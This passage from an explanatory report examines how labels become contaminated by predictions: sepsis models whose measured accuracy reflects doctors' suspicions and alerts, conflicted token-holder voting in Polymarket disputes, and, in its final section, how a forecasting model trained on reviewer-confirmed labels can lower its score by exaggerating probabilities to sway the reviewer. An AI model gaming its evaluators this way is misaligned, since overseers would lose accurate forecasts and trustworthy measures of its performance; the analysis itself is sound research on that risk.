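A sepsis model can also perform well in evaluations because its inputs reflect doctors' existing concern about a patient. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and included antibiotics among the inputs. A doctor's decision to prescribe them could therefore raise the patient's score.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's accuracy came from scores it gave after doctors had begun to act. The study used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Its main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

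| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how ill a patient is. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A study that excludes every score after the official onset of sepsis can therefore still include many scores from after the doctor had recognised it. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Donna Tjandra, one of the researchers, warns that testing a model on such data can make it look strong without showing that it would help clinicians.

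Here, the doctor's suspicion affects both the score and the label. Unlike a label created by an alert, this label would be the same if the hospital switched the model off. The test could meet the offline condition and still give a misleading idea of how much doctors would learn from the model.

Another, simpler cause of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is that less information is available earlier in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. If the Epic model also lost 0.09 for this reason, more than half of its 0.15 drop did not come from losing access to signs of doctors' suspicions.

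Some Michigan doctors could see the Epic alerts, so the alerts might also have influenced the labels. Kamran and colleagues doubt that this affected their findings, because an earlier study at the same hospital excluded hospital stays in which alerts could appear and found almost the same accuracy before onset (0.63).

A model that uses no treatment data can still do best on the cases doctors have already noticed. Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, built a model that uses the triage nurse's written note and the patient's vital signs. It caught 97.5% of sepsis cases in which staff had ordered sepsis screening or a blood culture within half an hour of triage, but 76% of the others. The nurse's wording may have revealed a suspicion of sepsis in the first group, or those patients may have been more obviously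 ill. Either way, the 76% is the better guide to how the model would do on patients staff might miss.

### Treatment that hides a correct prediction

Treatment can also make a good model look bad by changing what happens to the patient, as when prompt antibiotics made the correct pneumonia warning look like a false alarm. This lowers measured accuracy, whereas alerts that trigger the actions counted as the outcome raise it.

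In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated the problem by changing the records behind a published hospital model. They assumed that doctors treated some flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and that treatment prevented some of the predicted events. The model's measured accuracy fell as doctors acted more often and treatment worked better, although its predictions had not changed. A hospital that relied on these figures might abandon a model that was helping doctors prevent the events it predicted.

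The researchers propose a correction. Let D be the event that the model predicts and A an alert. Let CE be the change in the overall rate of D that the alerts cause, which is negative if they prevent events. Then the share of alerts that would have been right without any extra treatment is

P(D | A) − CE / P(A).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an alert, and 40 of these 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent 20 of the 40 events, so the alert appears to be right 20% of the time. The alerts have lowered the overall event rate by 20 in 1,000, or 0.02. The correction therefore gives the correct 40% (0.20 + 0.02/0.10).

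In practice, nobody can count the 20 prevented events directly, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from how much more treatment patients receive after the model's introduction and how well the treatment works. In simulations, their corrected figures closely matched the true ones. The uncorrected share of correct alerts was about 65% too low in relative terms when alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. To use the method, a hospital would need an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect, and it can't fully test whether its estimate is unbiased. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts and that each patient has a single prediction, but Epic's newer sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

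In sepsis, antibiotics can affect the label in both directions. They help a patient meet the Sepsis-3 criteria because they count as evidence that a doctor suspected infection, but they may also prevent the organ dysfunction that the criteria require. The first effect makes the alert look better and the second makes it look worse, so its measured accuracy could stay steady after its introduction even if both are present. Ansari and colleagues correct only for the second effect, because they assume that treatment changes the label by changing what happens to the patient.

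### A validation with live alerts

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four American health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. Staff could see the new model's alerts throughout, while the old model kept running in the background with its scores hidden from them.

The researchers first took each patient's highest score before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then repeated the test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, which they treated as the moment when a clinician recognised sepsis. Finally, they scored every prediction separately, according to whether sepsis followed within 4 hours, within 12 hours or at any later point in the stay. The AUROCs were as follows:

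| Test | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Highest score before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Each score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Each score, sepsis during the stay | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

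At a threshold that flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Sepsis followed 2–4% of individual predictions above the threshold within 4 hours, 3–5% within 12 hours, and 13–26% at some point in the stay. The test excluded 10–30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because these patients met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without having had a blood count, which the model needs for a reliable early score.

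The small drop in the second row is good evidence that the new model depends much less than the old one on doctors' suspicions, but it doesn't show that the alerts had no effect on the labels. If a doctor orders a culture because of an alert, the alert comes before the order, so the test still counts the alert as a correct early warning. In the study, correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinician recognition, depending on the site, and some of that time may have been the delay before staff responded to the alert.

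Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have changed how often doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and so inflated the model's accuracy. They argue that the problem was limited because sepsis rates did not differ significantly from earlier rates at the same sites, and because all four sites had already been using alerts from the old model.

Stable rates are evidence against a very large effect. Take 10,000 stays with 330 sepsis labels, 198 of them in flagged patients. If alerts had created half of those 198 labels, the sepsis rate without them would have been 2.3% instead of 3.3%, and the hospitals would probably have noticed the difference. If alerts had created a tenth, the rate would have been 3.1%, a difference that is easy to miss. But the old model's alerts were also prompting orders during the earlier period, so the comparison can show only whether the new alerts created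 more labels than the old ones, not how many either set created.

The study also found that the new model was more accurate than the old one at every site. That comparison may favour the new model, because doctors saw its alerts, but not the old model's, when they made the labels. The Turbo parser had the same advantage when researchers scored it against corrected versions of its own output.

Two studies in which staff could not see the new model's scores suggest that this advantage doesn't explain most of its performance. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 against Sepsis-3 at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found 0.86 at three hospitals around Boston. Both figures fall within the range that Wong and colleagues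 found with live alerts. However, the hospitals had different patients, and only some had trained the model on local data, so these comparisons could still hide a moderate effect.

Dutta and colleagues also checked whether accuracy depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they left out scores after the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they left out those after the first lactate order. They write in their discussion that accuracy did not fall significantly before clinical recognition, which overlooks the lactate result. The fall may be partly due to a change in which patients the test included, since a second measure of accuracy, which rises when sepsis is more common, increased at the same time.

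### Timing and the choice of score

Tuttle and colleagues found that the model's AUROC was 0.86 when they used one score per hospital stay and 0.62 when they judged predictions hour by hour. The share of correct alerts also fell, from 14.5% to about 4%.

For the higher figure, the researchers took each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. This ignores any false alarms raised days before a patient became septic. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them. For the lower figure, the researchers checked every hour, starting two hours after admission, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours.

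Staff could not see these scores, so the gap can't be due to alerts prompting the actions that were counted as outcomes. The lower figure isn't necessarily correct either, because Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions over eight hours and found 0.84, though they used a locally trained model and combined the hours differently.

Live alerts could affect the hourly test just by changing when doctors place orders. Suppose a patient already has organ dysfunction, and a doctor who doesn't see the alert would order a culture and antibiotics ten hours after it. With an eight-hour limit, the alert counts as wrong. If the doctor sees the alert and places the orders an hour after it, the patient meets the criteria within the limit and the alert counts as right. The patient gets a sepsis label in both cases, so the hospital's sepsis rate doesn't change, and the check that reassured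 Wong and colleagues would miss this effect.

### What changes when staff see the alert

The best evidence on how alerts affect orders comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial in five Saudi hospitals. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes an alert that nurses and doctors had to acknowledge. Wards started with the alert running out of sight and switched to the visible version in random order. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, with no machine learning. Critical Care Reviews gives these figures for patients who triggered it:

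| | Hidden alert (5,394 patients) | Visible alert (4,299 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 49.9% | 60.3% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 6.8% | 14.4% |

So staff who could see the alert ordered more cultures and gave more antibiotics, the two actions that together count as suspected infection under Sepsis-3. The published summary doesn't report how many patients had both. If everyone with a culture also received antibiotics, the share with both rose from 49.9% to 60.3%, or by about a fifth. If cultures and antibiotics were unrelated, it rose from 36% to 49%, or by about a third. Either increase is well short of the doubling in the worked example, but large enough to distort a comparison between two models.

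These figures are not adjusted for differences between the groups. Patients whose alerts were visible may have needed more treatment anyway, because the trial ran during the pandemic and more of the patients admitted to wards with visible alerts had Covid-19 or weakened immune systems. But staff also acknowledged about 12% of the alerts that were supposed to be hidden, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

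The trial also found a 15% relative reduction in hospital deaths after statistical adjustment, although the raw death rates were almost the same (3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without). If the alerts did save lives, a study that used death as the outcome would count some of their successes as false alarms.

A reassuring result can also change the label. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes a hospital that introduced a sepsis test with results in three bands. Among patients in the lowest band, the share who had blood cultures fell from 48% in the first month to between 24% and 37% in the following months, while cultures became more common in the highest band. If the test wrongly reassures a doctor, the patient may never have the culture that would have shown the test was wrong.

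Diagnoses seem to change less than orders do. During a shortage of blood-culture bottles, a hospital network trained its staff and added an on-screen message to reduce unnecessary cultures. *Efficacy of a Multicenter Hospital Network's Approach to Enacting Blood Culture Stewardship* reports that the number of patients with cultures fell by 34% over 90 days, from 7,566 to 4,961, but the number with diagnosed sepsis fell by only 7%, from 2,322 to 2,160. Most of the avoided cultures were probably for patients who would not have been diagnosed with sepsis anyway. An alert that adds cultures might likewise change recorded diagnoses less than it changes labels built from orders.

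Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, however. Lactate testing among American patients with suspected sepsis rose from 55% in late 2013 to 77% in late 2017. A national quality measure took effect midway through this period, but *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* found that the measure did not change the trend, and the evidence for an immediate jump depended on the statistical model. A hospital that switched on an alert during those years could have credited the alert with an increase that was already under way.

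Dutta and colleagues raise a related concern about a study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's first model. That study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis code die. If an alert leads doctors to add the code for 50 patients with milder sepsis, one of whom dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alert saved no lives.

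None of these studies measures how many extra patients met a sepsis definition because staff saw an alert. SCREEN comes closest, but a full answer would require applying the same definition to both groups and then checking which of the extra patients were really infected.

The same mechanism could affect diagnoses of delirium, a state of sudden confusion that staff can easily miss unless they check for it. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* describes a live model that predicts delirium after heart surgery, and credits it with improving care through more screening. If staff screen flagged patients more often, they will find more of the delirium in that group, and the model will look more accurate. The article doesn't compare delirium diagnoses with and without the alerts, so the size of any effect there is unknown.

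## People who settle forecasting questions and disputed prediction markets

The label for a forecast about a public event comes from a resolver, the person, group or system that records what happened. On a prediction market, the forecast is the price, which the resolver, like anyone else, can see while deciding. Some resolvers also have money on the answer.

People on a prediction market buy and sell shares in the answer to a question. A Yes share pays $1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so a buyer who thinks Yes has a 70% chance should be willing to pay up to 70 cents. A price of 70 cents is the crowd's prediction that Yes has roughly a 70% chance. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. In 1,136 markets on basketball games, pre-game prices matched how often teams won so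 closely that a statistical correction hardly improved them. Basketball is a fair test of the crowd because it takes little judgement to tell from the final score which team won.

Researchers can use the same resolutions to train and test AI forecasters. Jia and colleagues offer their dataset for this purpose, with a trading history and a final answer for more than 2.4 million markets. Researchers then score the AI forecaster and the crowd against the same answers, including any that the crowd's own price helped to produce.

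### Why wording leaves room for judgement

Each question on Polymarket has a short title and a longer set of rules, and the rules, not the title, determine the answer. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, the rules specify an end date, the source that will settle the question and how to treat awkward cases.

The rules of a prediction market can't cover every case. In June 2026 the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The rules of a $345 million market required a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Two people could agree on what the announcement said and still disagree about whether it met that requirement.

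Sometimes it is hard to decide what to accept as evidence. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Reporters asked Trump that month whether he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, and he said he had. Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. Polymarket announced that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken, and the market resolved No.

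### Staff and token holders

Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, settles its own markets. A spokesperson told Devor that the company tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario. Kalshi handles any disputes under rules it has filed with a federal regulator, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Metaculus, a forecasting site where people compete on accuracy instead of betting, also leaves resolution to its staff.

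Company staff who settle questions don't need to guess how a majority will vote, and their employer can forbid them to bet. But they can see the forecast as easily as anyone else, and the company may prefer the answer that upsets fewer customers. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rate settlement by the operator highly for correcting mistakes and preventing manipulation, but they assume the operator is trustworthy. The drawback they emphasise is the labour, since staff have to attend to every market.

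Since 2022, Polymarket's international site, where most of the company's trading happens, has sent disputes to people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) says that using outside voters strengthened the company's argument that it was a decentralised offshore platform beyond the reach of American regulators. Polymarket's newer American platform does not use UMA.

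### How a disputed market reaches a vote

The procedure has five steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, usually $750. Polymarket's guide says anyone can do this, but Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) reports that UMA restricted the right to 37 approved addresses in August 2025.
2. Anyone has two hours to challenge the answer by putting down an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer is final.
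3. A challenge leads to a second proposal. If someone challenges that too, the question goes to a vote, after one or two days of debate on the chat platform Discord.
4. Token holders vote, with one vote for each token they have staked, or locked into the system. They submit their votes in encrypted form for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24.
5. Voters who chose the losing answer, or did not vote, lose a small part of their stake to those who chose the winning one.

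According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, at least 5 million tokens must be voted and 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer, or the question moves to another round. Voters lose 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote.

The procedure has no separate answer key, so a vote is "wrong" if it differs from the winning answer. OpenZeppelin (2022), a security firm that audited the system's code, describes the penalty more exactly as a transfer from minority and absent voters to majority voters.

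The bonds also affect which answers reach a vote. Whoever wins a challenge recovers their own bond and takes half of the other side's, so a challenger gains $375 or loses $750. If p is the chance of winning, a challenge pays on average only when

375p > 750(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

Someone with no bet on the market has little reason to challenge an answer that is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but a trader with thousands of dollars at stake has good reason to. Doubtful answers in small markets may therefore go unchallenged, while people with a lot to lose bring the disputes that do occur.

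### Information, money and the majority

Suppose a voter opens a disputed question and sees Yes trading at 95 cents. Traders may have found a local news report that the voter missed, in which case the voter is justified in moving towards Yes, just as a doctor is justified in trusting a reliable model. But once a dispute begins, people trade on how they expect the vote to go, so a voter who treats the price as evidence about the event may be learning only what traders expect voters to do.

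Money can influence the voter too. Suppose a voter has staked 2 million tokens, about a tenth of a typical vote before UMA changed its system in 2023. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, the stake is worth about $1 million, and the voter would lose 0.1% of it, or $1,020, for a losing vote. If they also hold 20,000 Yes shares, a Yes result is worth $20,000 more to them than a No result. Voting Yes when they believe the answer is No would be profitable if it raised the chance of a Yes result by a little over five percentage points, which someone with a tenth of the votes could plausibly do.

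Polymarket told Devor that the penalties create a strong disincentive to vote against a verifiable outcome "regardless of any external position", but the arithmetic doesn't support this for a voter with a large bet. UMA also relies on a bigger deterrent, the loss of the token's value. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* assumes that the token would become worthless if someone corrupted a vote, which would cost this voter the whole $1 million. The FAQ concedes that this is "probably not entirely true", because an attacker could sell some tokens before the price collapsed, though a seven-day wait to withdraw a stake makes that harder.

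A voter's own bet can give them a reason to choose a label that contradicts the market price. Liu and colleagues point out that once the true answer becomes clear, shares in the false one cost almost nothing. Someone can buy those shares and try to win the vote. If they succeed, a crowd that predicted correctly will appear to have been wrong.

The third influence is the wish to vote with the majority, which affects even voters who have no bet. If a voter thinks No is correct but sees a 90% chance that Yes will win, voting No will probably cost them money, so they do best by voting the way they expect most others to.

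UMA's designers intended voters to think about one another in this way. They rely on Schelling points, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which are answers people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose them. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) argues that the truth is often the most obvious Schelling point if voters can't see one another's votes. Hiding the votes stops people from copying each other and makes bribery risky, because the briber can't check how someone voted until it is too late. If voters judge independently, their separate mistakes should also tend to cancel out.

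This works well when the truth is plain. When the rules support two readings, voters need another way to guess how the others will vote, and the price is an obvious candidate. It is a single number that everyone can see, and everyone knows that the others can see it too. Trading continues throughout the vote, so the price stays visible while the votes are hidden. UMA calls the result "blind consensus", but the voters have seen the forecast, so their labels are not blind in the sense that matters for scoring it. Voters who see the same price can also share its errors, as annotators who see the same suggestion can.

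The system also cannot stop voters from announcing how they will vote. On the evening of 29 March, the odds that Trump had talked to Xi rose to 96.5% without any fresh news. Devor attributes the rise to a voter with about 10% of the voting power, who had announced a Yes vote on Discord. Polymarket then published its statement about credible reporting, dozens of voters switched to No, and the odds reversed.

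In this case the price followed the voters' intentions. A price from the last days of a dispute may therefore match the answer because traders knew how people were going to vote, even if no voter looked at it. To measure how well a crowd predicted an event, a researcher should use prices from before the dispute began. A high price also does not decide a vote, since the voters who switched abandoned a 96.5% favourite when Polymarket gave them a clearer indication of how the majority would vote.

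### Voters with bets

In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* published an analysis of the public records of UMA votes and Polymarket trades. As Chepkova reports, it linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the result, and in most disputes the ten largest wallets had more than half the votes. The essay *Strange Judges* reports more than 300 disputes in which a voter had a stake.

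For *Barron's*, Devor randomly sampled 50 Polymarket questions that UMA voters had settled over four months and found conflicts of interest to be more common. Voters had open bets on 36 of the questions, and in every case they voted for the answer they had bet on.

The plausible range around 36 out of 50 is wide, about 58% to 83%, but even the low end is far above one in five. The two newspapers covered different periods and may have counted different things as a stake. It is safer to conclude that conflicts of interest are common than to rely on either figure.

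Honest voters would also produce the perfect match seen between bets and votes. Someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is Yes may buy Yes shares and later vote Yes for the same reason. A voter who changes their mind may sell the shares before voting and so not be counted. The match would be strong evidence of bias only if people had voted for answers they did not believe, and the records of trades and votes can't show what anyone believed.

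A better test would use people who bought their shares before the ambiguous event happened, since they could not have based their bets on a particular reading of it. If those who held Yes shares then voted Yes more often than people without bets in the same dispute, the bets would be a likely reason. This would not prove dishonesty, since people can sincerely persuade themselves of a reading that pays them.

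Some voters defend voting on markets in which they hold positions. A prominent voter known as Scout, who had admitted to doing so regularly, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". A group called UMA.rocks removed him over allegations of market manipulation. His argument is crude but has some force, because the people who have read a market's rules most closely are often those who have bet on it, and a random outsider might do worse. The argument is much weaker as a defence of using the resulting labels to measure how good the traders' predictions were.

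UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told *Barron's* that the conflicted votes were too small to change any result. Even if he is right, removing those votes would not remove the voters' influence on others, and the Trump–Xi market moved sharply after a single announcement. The concentration of voting power also matters more than the number of voters with conflicts. Dina reports that nine token holders control half of the voting power. If they hold half the staked tokens and vote together, no answer can reach the 65% threshold without them.

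Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and promised improvements. The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token* describes a planned token that may replace UMA in disputes. A new token would not by itself change the incentive to vote with the majority.

### A mineral deal, a suit and 32 bitcoins

The three best-known disputes went wrong, or seemed to, for different reasons. In one market, with about $7 million in trading, people bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. In March, someone proposed settling it as Yes, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but voters upheld it. Liu and colleagues use the case as their main example of a failed settlement.

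Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* says that a single wallet cast about 25% of the votes and swung the market. Under the 65% rule, that wallet couldn't have decided the result alone, so many other voters must also have backed Yes. The result doesn't show whether some of them believed it, had bets, or expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. Polymarket called the incident "unprecedented" and declined to refund traders, although it had done so in a different dispute because it thought the vote was wrong.

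Whatever the voters' reasons, a forecaster who gave the deal a 5% chance of happening by the end of March would have received a bad score for a good prediction.

The second case concerned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who had dressed in military style since the Russian invasion of 2022. Traders bet on whether he would wear a suit before July 2025. That June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. The market, whose size The Defiant puts at $237 million, still resolved No. Everyone could see the same photographs, so the facts were not in doubt and more evidence would not have helped. Like the doctors who graded retinal photographs, the voters had to decide which category the picture belonged to, but they could also see which category the market favoured.

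The third dispute concerned Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin. People traded more than $60 million in a market on whether it would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company disclosed in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May.

Holders of Yes shares argued that Strategy had sold bitcoin before the deadline and that its own filing proved it. Others replied that the sale was not confirmed until after the deadline. Polymarket took the second view in a note it added on 1 June: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Two proposals to settle the market as No had been challenged, so the question went to a vote. By then Yes was trading at about 12 cents. On 3 June, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's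 *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

Polymarket's guide allows such notes as long as they don't change the fundamental intent of a question. The disagreement is therefore about whether the note explained the original rules or replaced them. The investment firm Galaxy Research saw it as a conflict between rules about an event and a later requirement for confirmation. Versions of the same market with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already resolved Yes without a dispute, so the sale was not in question.

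The near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that No was the better reading. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) reports that some token holders defended No on its merits, pointing to the late announcement. But a voter who disagreed still had good reason to vote No, because Polymarket's note, the market price and the penalty for joining the minority all favoured it. One trader, who said he had lost $500,000, argued that voters had to vote No even if they thought it ridiculous, because the answer was now in the rules.

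Two traders, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket, Coplan and others in New York on 3 July. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) lists breach of contract and deceptive practices among their claims. They say Polymarket changed the terms after the event, and they want damages that include the $1 per share a Yes result would have paid. There was no news of a ruling by early December 2026. Even if they win, datasets built from Polymarket's records will still list the answer as No unless someone corrects them.

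### How many labels are at risk

Polymarket's strongest reply is that such disputes are rare. The company told Devor that 0.21% of its markets had reached a UMA vote in the previous 12 months. Jia and colleagues counted 4,334 disputes and 2.12 million proposed answers up to September 2026, a similar rate of about 0.2%. Many of the disputes are also mundane cases of the system catching a mistake. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied concerned answers proposed before the question was due to be settled.

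If a quarter of disputed markets were settled incorrectly, about one label in 2,000 would be wrong because of those disputes. That would make almost no difference to a forecaster's average score across all of Polymarket.

The rate could be much higher in a test made up of important political questions. Polymarket has a huge number of routine contracts, such as those on sports results, that need little interpretation. A researcher testing whether an AI system understands world affairs will probably leave most of these out and keep the questions about wars and treaties. The number of votes is also growing. Devor counted 354 in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

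Suppose a researcher compares the crowd with an AI forecaster on 200 political questions, ten of which go to a vote. Each gets 150 of the other 190 right. On the ten disputed questions, the AI favours the true answer every time and the crowd does so six times, but the voters choose the crowd's favourite in all ten. The scores are then:

| | Truly correct | Correct according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
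| Crowd | 156 (78%) | 160 (80%) |
| AI forecaster | 160 (80%) | 156 (78%) |

The crowd gets the higher score even though the AI is the better forecaster. Scoring the crowd does not meet the offline condition, but scoring the AI does if nobody in the market saw its forecasts. The AI could recover the lost points by copying the market price, which would make it less accurate. If the voters had chosen the long shot in a few disputes, as a large bettor might want them to, both forecasters could have lost points for correct predictions.

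No one knows how often voters follow the market price because they have seen it. The newspaper analyses looked for financial conflicts, and in real disputes the price changes along with the news, the debate on Discord and the voters' own bets, so its effect is hard to isolate. There may be no published test yet of whether seeing a forecast alone can sway a resolver who has nothing to gain from the answer.

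A simple experiment could separate the effect of seeing a market price from the effect of being paid to vote with the majority. Researchers could pay people a flat fee to settle old disputes from the rules and the evidence, and show them the real price, a reversed price or no price. Any difference between these groups would come from people treating the price as information or being anchored by it. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with other people who are paid for matching the majority, to measure how much the voting incentive adds. Participants must not remember how the disputes ended, which rules out the dispute over Zelensky's suit.

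## Whether training on confirmed labels rewards persuading the confirmer

Training makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score comes from a reviewer who has seen the output, an output that sways the reviewer can score well without being right. It may seem to follow that any model trained on confirmed labels learns to persuade, but the conclusion needs four premises:

1. The label depends on the output.
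2. The model's score comes from that label.
3. Training gives the model credit for changes in the label that its own output causes.
4. The model can vary its output in ways that win confirmation without making it more accurate.

The first premise has strong support in ambiguous cases. For instance, when people sorted the vaccine conversations, seeing GPT-4's suggestions more than doubled the share of its themes that they chose. The premise fails when the evidence settles the answer, as a final score does in basketball. The second premise depends on which labels a team chooses to train on. A hospital can show its doctors the model's flags and still train the model on the verdicts of a panel that never saw them.

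The third and fourth premises are easier to overlook. Whether they hold depends on how the developers train the model and what kind of output it produces.

### How a forecast can gain by exaggerating

Suppose the chest X-ray model displays a probability instead of a flag. Among patients whose films show a certain kind of faint shadow, let q be the true probability of pneumonia, p the probability on the screen, and r the chance that the doctor writes "pneumonia". A simple model of the doctor's behaviour is

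r = (1 − λ)q + λp.

Here λ is the influence weight, the share of the label's probability that comes from the displayed prediction rather than the case. If λ is 0, the prediction has no influence and the offline condition holds, and if λ is 1, the doctor copies the displayed prediction.

The formula assumes that doctors working alone would record pneumonia at the true rate. It also assumes that influence is linear, so raising the displayed figure from 60% to 70% moves the label as much as raising it from 90% to 100%. Real doctors might distrust extreme figures, or react only when the figure crosses some threshold. The numbers below therefore illustrate an incentive but don't estimate its size in any hospital.

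A common way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared error (p − y)², where y is 1 if the label is positive and 0 if it is negative. Lower is better. The expected loss is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p².

If r is fixed, this is lowest when p = r, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it expects. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on them assumes the forecast can't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

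Let q = 0.6 and λ = 0.5. An honest report of 0.6 leaves r at 0.6, and the expected loss is 0.24. A report of 1.0 raises r to 0.8. The loss is then 0 on the 80% of labels that are positive and 1 on the other 20%, so exaggerating lowers the expected loss to 0.20. Measured against the patients' true condition, the expected loss for a report of 1.0 would be 0.40, because 40% of them don't have pneumonia.

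Weaker influence gives a much weaker incentive. With λ = 0.2, the best report is about 0.633, and it improves the expected loss by less than 0.001. In general, when λ is below 0.5, the best report is further from 50% than the honest one by a factor of

(1 − λ)/(1 − 2λ),

up to the limits of 0 and 1. For λ = 0.2 the factor is 4/3, which turns a distance of 0.10 into 0.133. Cases that are already fairly clear get pushed all the way. If q is 0.9, the best report at the same λ is 1.0.

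In all these examples the exaggerated report stays on the correct side of 50%, so a hospital that only wanted a yes or no would get the same answer. This assumes that unaided doctors are right on average. Suppose they would record pneumonia in only 40% of these cases when the true figure is 60%, and that λ is 0.5. An accurate report of 0.6 then has an expected loss of 0.26. The lowest expected loss is 0.20, for a report of 0, which matches the doctors' mistaken leaning against pneumonia but expresses it with complete confidence.

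Uneven influence can have a similar effect. If doctors ignore low figures but give any figure above 50% a weight of 0.7, the score rewards false alarms. On films where the true probability is 0.4, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.24, while a report of 1.0 has an expected loss of 0.18.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that the problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it equals the probability of the outcome once the forecaster has made it. For each scoring rule of this kind, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest,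 unless it is at the edge of the range.

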